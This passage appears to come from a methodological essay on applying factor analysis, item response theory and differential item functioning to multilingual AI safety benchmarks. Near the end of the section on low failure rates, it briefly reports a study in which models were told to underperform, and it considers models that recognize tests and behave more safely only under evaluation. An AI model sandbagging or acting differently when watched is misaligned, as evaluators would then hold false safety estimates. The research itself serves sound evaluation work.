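The study would be expensive but possible. It would collect ten responses to each harmful prompt from each of 100 models, or three million responses in total, about one and a half times as many as Zhang and colleagues collected.

### Why one response per prompt is too few

Zhang and colleagues chose ten responses per prompt after running a simulation in which a single factor determined how safe each model was. With one response per prompt, the largest component in the data explained only 24% of the variance. It explained 73% with ten responses and more than 85% with 30.

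A simple formula comes close to these figures. If the random variation in a single response is r times as large as the variation due to the factor, averaging k responses divides the random part by k, and the factor's share is

1 / (1 + r/k)

A share of 24% at k = 1 implies that r is about 3.2. The formula then gives 76% for 10 responses and 90% for 30.

An analyst with only one response per prompt could conclude from the 24% that safety has many dimensions, when the rest of the variance was mostly chance. Repeating each prompt matters less for models run with little randomness, since they tend to get the same verdict each time. It also can't remove errors that recur on every run, such as a mistranslation or a judge's bias, as the work on generalizability showed.

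### From structure to single prompts

With 100 models, the analyst can't begin with a factor analysis of all the prompts, because two cells alone contain 240. Averaging the 20 goals in each area reduces each cell to six scores. All 25 cells together would still have 150 scores, more than the number of models, so the analyst has to compare a few cells at a time.

For example, direct questions and translation requests, both in English, have 12 scores between them. These scores provide 12 averages and 78 variances and covariances, or 90 numbers to fit. The configural model, with one θ for each task, has 43 parameters: 12 intercepts, 12 loadings, 12 residual variances, six correlations between the residuals of matching scores, and one correlation between the two θs. That leaves 47 degrees of freedom to test whether the structure fits. If translation requests need two factors and direct questions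 need one, the analyst should stop and report the tasks separately.

If the structure holds, the analyst next sets the loadings equal, and then the intercepts. Each step equates six pairs of parameters but lets the analyst estimate one more property of θ in translation (its spread in the first step and its average in the second), so it adds a net five constraints. Many safe rates will be close to 100%, so the analysis should use log-odds or thresholds instead of raw percentages.

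Averages over 20 goals can hide shifts in opposite directions, so the analyst also has to test each goal for differential item functioning (DIF). Experts should choose the anchor goals before seeing any results. Partial invariance is enough to compare θ if only a few goals shift. If most shift, separate scores for each task are less misleading than an adjusted total.

The researchers should also decide in advance how large a shift matters for their planned comparisons. None of these steps can detect a shift that affects every goal equally, so the written criteria and human checks are as important as the statistics.

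### Few models and many prompts

Safety benchmarks have far fewer test takers than school exams and usually far more items. The table compares three benchmarks from *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* with part of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. The TIMSS sample sizes are those Kaptur and Zhang give for 15 countries and regions.

| Test | Test takers | Items |
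|---|---|---|
| TIMSS 2019, one grade 8 math booklet | 326–1,480 per country or region | 29 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 |

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined how this imbalance affects item response theory (IRT). They simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language model benchmarks and compared four estimation methods. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when θ was not normally distributed.

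Item response theory (IRT) may have worked poorly on SafetyBench because there were too few models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* held back ten of the 29 models for testing, which left 19 to estimate the properties of more than 11,000 items. Prompts chosen at random reproduced the ranking of the ten models better than prompts chosen with IRT. The small number of models can't be the whole explanation, though, because IRT did slightly better than random choice on WMDP, which also had 29 models.

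*Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites Jiang and colleagues' warning that 30 test takers are too few to recover item parameters well, and follows their advice to check this by simulation. The analyst treats the fitted values as the truth, generates artificial verdicts from them, and refits the model. For the study described here, the artificial data should include DIF of a known size. If the analysis usually misses it, finding no DIF of that size in the real data is weak evidence that there is none.

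Researchers can also pool their results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository of evaluation results, and the three datasets it analyzes with IRT have 46 to 69 models each. Pooling works only if everyone used the same prompts, settings and judge, because otherwise the pooled data would contain the differences the study is meant to detect. A single team can also test more models than most safety studies do. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a personality inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

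### Models that are related to one another

Even 244 models provide less information than 244 unrelated people would, because models in the same family share training data and methods. If each family has m models, and ρ is the correlation between the θs of models in the same family, n models are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations of 16 base models, m is about 3.8 and ρ is 0.997, so the effective number is 16. If ρ were 0.5 within Zierahn and colleagues' 49 families, the 244 models would be worth about 82.

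An analyst can allow for this by calculating standard errors by family and repeating the analysis, leaving out one family at a time. Neither step accounts for similarities between families, whose models may have been trained on much of the same web text or on one another's outputs.

Adding unusual models, such as ones with their safety training removed, would make the pool more varied. But *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that IRT parameters depend on the population tested. A prompt that separates these models from ordinary ones may be useless for comparing two commercial products.

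### Low failure rates and missing anchors

A prompt gives the most information about a model that has an even chance of responding safely. In the two-parameter model, the information from one response is a²P(1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the probability of a safe response. At P = 0.98 this is about one thirteenth of its value at P = 0.50, so the analyst needs about 13 times as many responses for the same precision.

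On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models had safe rates above 0.95. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that IRT still separates these models, with θ ranging from 1.19 to 6.06. However, a model with a safe rate of 0.999 failed only one prompt, so one wrong verdict could noticeably change its θ.

Rare failures also make it hard to measure how prompts are related. If two of 100 models fail one prompt and two fail another, usually no model fails both, so a table of the two prompts' results has an empty cell. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists empty cells as a known problem for tetrachoric correlations, a standard measure of how pass-or-fail items are related. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the Mantel-Haenszel test gave no result for about 32% of the combinations of prompt and language, because some of the groups it compares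 were empty or nearly empty.

Repeated sampling also helps by producing more failures to compare. A model that fails 2% of the time will produce two or three failures in 120 single responses and about 24 in 1,200. Grading severity instead of recording only pass or fail may add little, since Zhang and colleagues found that most responses got one of the two extreme grades and that a statistical model using the grades barely changed the rankings. Jailbreaks would raise the failure rate, but the scores might then depend on how well models recognize disguised harmful requests.

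Anchors are a harder problem because strict purification left none in MultiJail. One response is to have several experts choose anchor sets independently and repeat the comparison with each. If a model looks less safe in Swahili with every set, the choice of anchors matters little, but if it looks less safe with some sets and safer with others, the data don't support a comparison.

Models may also recognize some tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to underperform. When the models did so only on certain categories, an unusual pattern of passes and failures exposed 90% of the runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Models that changed their behavior uniformly looked like ordinary models with a different θ. If a model recognized direct questions as a test but took translation for ordinary work, it might behave more safely only on the direct questions. The analysis would then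 show a real difference in safety between the tasks, although the model would be no safer with real users who asked direct questions.

### How international school tests deal with the problem

Analysts of international school tests have faced a version of this problem for decades. Full invariance across dozens of countries is rare, so they look for questions that misfit in particular countries. TIMSS and PISA use the root mean square deviation (RMSD), which measures how far a country's observed curve for a question lies from the expected one, averaged over θ. An RMSD of 0.10 means that the chance of a right answer is typically off by about ten percentage points.

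When a question's common parameters fit poorly in one country, PISA's analysts can give it separate parameters there and keep the common ones elsewhere. This large-scale use of partial invariance lets PISA compare countries without assuming that every question works identically everywhere. However, countries with many separate parameters have fewer questions in common with the rest.

The cutoffs for flagging faulty questions are a weakness of these tests. Kaptur and Zhang report that TIMSS uses 0.10 and PISA has used 0.12 and 0.15, all without justification. In their simulations, even 0.10 let too many faulty questions through, and cutoffs adapted to the test conditions worked better.

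Safety researchers shouldn't borrow these cutoffs. Suppose a prompt's safe rate falls from 98% to 93% in Hindi for models at every level of θ. The RMSD is 0.05, which all three cutoffs would allow, but the attack success rate has risen from 2% to 7%.

Having many groups is also a problem in both fields. A University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), argues that existing DIF methods become impractical with dozens of groups, and develops one that pools evidence about each item across groups. The thesis also treats ways of presenting a question to a language model, such as the order of the answer options, as groups. In data from five models and 6,005 such configurations, scores depended strongly on the configuration, more so for some models than others. Methods like this could easily handle 25 cells, but data from five models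 can't show whether the same factor structure holds in each configuration.

### Short tests inherit the faults of long ones

A study with millions of responses is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers will want shorter versions, which IRT is good at producing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests from more than 5,000 items, and each test's estimate was typically within about 5% of a standard deviation of the estimate from the full set. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that about 31 prompts, chosen one at a time to suit the model, are enough for 95% reliability on AIR-Bench.

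These methods favor informative prompts, but a prompt can be very informative within each language and still be much harder in one of them. Such gaps are also less likely to cancel out in a short test. The median gap in MultiJail, 0.46, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 if the gaps are normally distributed. If they are also independent and average zero, the mean gap will typically be about 0.04 on all 315 prompts and 0.14 on a random 25. A mean gap of 0.14 is a fifth of the standard deviation of θ across Zhang and colleagues' configurations, and it would make every model look safer, or less safe, in one of the languages.

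Developers of short tests mostly check that the results agree with the full benchmark's, which can't reveal a bias that both share. Short tests can also disagree with the full benchmark. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) applied an item response theory method to capability benchmarks and found that, in the worst case, the short versions reversed the full benchmark's ranking of 12% of model pairs. Reversals were more common among the better models. It would be safer to test prompts for differential item functioning first, choose only from those that pass, and include the same goals in every framing and language.

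### If safety is a list or a worst case

All of this assumes that θ exists. Truong and colleagues leave safety out of their roadmap because the right response depends on context and values, which they consider a different problem from measuring ability. One could argue more strongly that "safe" is just a label for a list of behaviors, such as not helping with nerve agents and not leaking private data, that share no underlying trait.

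Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that were indistinguishable on a 40-item test, but the two models in a pair typically had different results on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. A single trait could also produce this pattern, so it supports the list view less strongly than it seems to. If two equally safe models each had an independent 88% chance of passing each item, their results would differ on about 21% of items. A hospital choosing between two such models would still want to know which items each one failed.

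How much the objection matters depends on what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, contrasts three accounts. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes differences in the scores, so a mere list can't be measured in this sense. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane hold that a particular interpretation or use of the scores needs support, and a list could be enough for that. Freiesleben favors the account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in which validity depends on whether scores relate to other measures as a theory predicts.

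An evaluator who takes the list view would replace the factor model with a separate result for each behavior. For example, if a model gives no usable nerve agent instructions in 300 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. The evaluator would publish such a limit for every behavior, task and language, without combining them.

A stricter alternative is to judge a model by its worst failure. Suppose one model fails 50 prompts out of 1,000 by writing insults, and another fails one by giving working instructions for a nerve agent. The second has the lower attack success rate but is clearly more dangerous. On this view, evaluators should search equally hard for failures in every task and language, then report the most serious one they found and how much effort it took to find. For catastrophic harms, this seems better than any average. It is less useful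 for common, milder harms, where the number of failures matters.

Neither alternative removes the need for comparable tests. A 1% limit means the same thing in English and Swahili only if the translated prompts are requests for the same help and the judges catch the same failures. Human checks are still needed to confirm this, though the factor analysis is not.

### If tools built for people don't suit models

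Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrated these tests on people, and the items may not relate to the same traits in a model. Contreras cites evidence that models refuse about 30% of the time on standard human scales and their scores differ by 5–20% between translations of the same item.

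This criticism mostly does not apply to safety benchmarks, because they were written for language models. It does partly apply to the statistical methods, which usually assume many independent test takers with normally distributed values of θ. A pool of models may instead form a few clusters, one for each developer's approach to safety training.

Sühr and colleagues would replace human tests with ones built on an explicit, falsifiable theory of how AI systems behave. Contreras's questionnaire for language models is one attempt at such a test. Sühr and colleagues say that new tests might build on psychometric methods or start from scratch, and they recommend measurement invariance as a way to check whether a human test works for models. Their argument is therefore a reason to test whether the assumptions of psychometric methods hold for models, and it gives little support to comparing raw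 scores instead.

Researchers can also run experiments on models that would be impossible on people. They could take one open model and train five versions with increasing amounts of safety data, covering every task and language equally. If the benchmark works the same way everywhere, scores should rise by similar amounts on the log-odds scale in all 25 combinations of task and language. This design doesn't need a large population of unrelated models. However, if the score in Swahili translation stayed flat, either the test could be insensitive or the training might not have worked there, so people would still have to read the responses.
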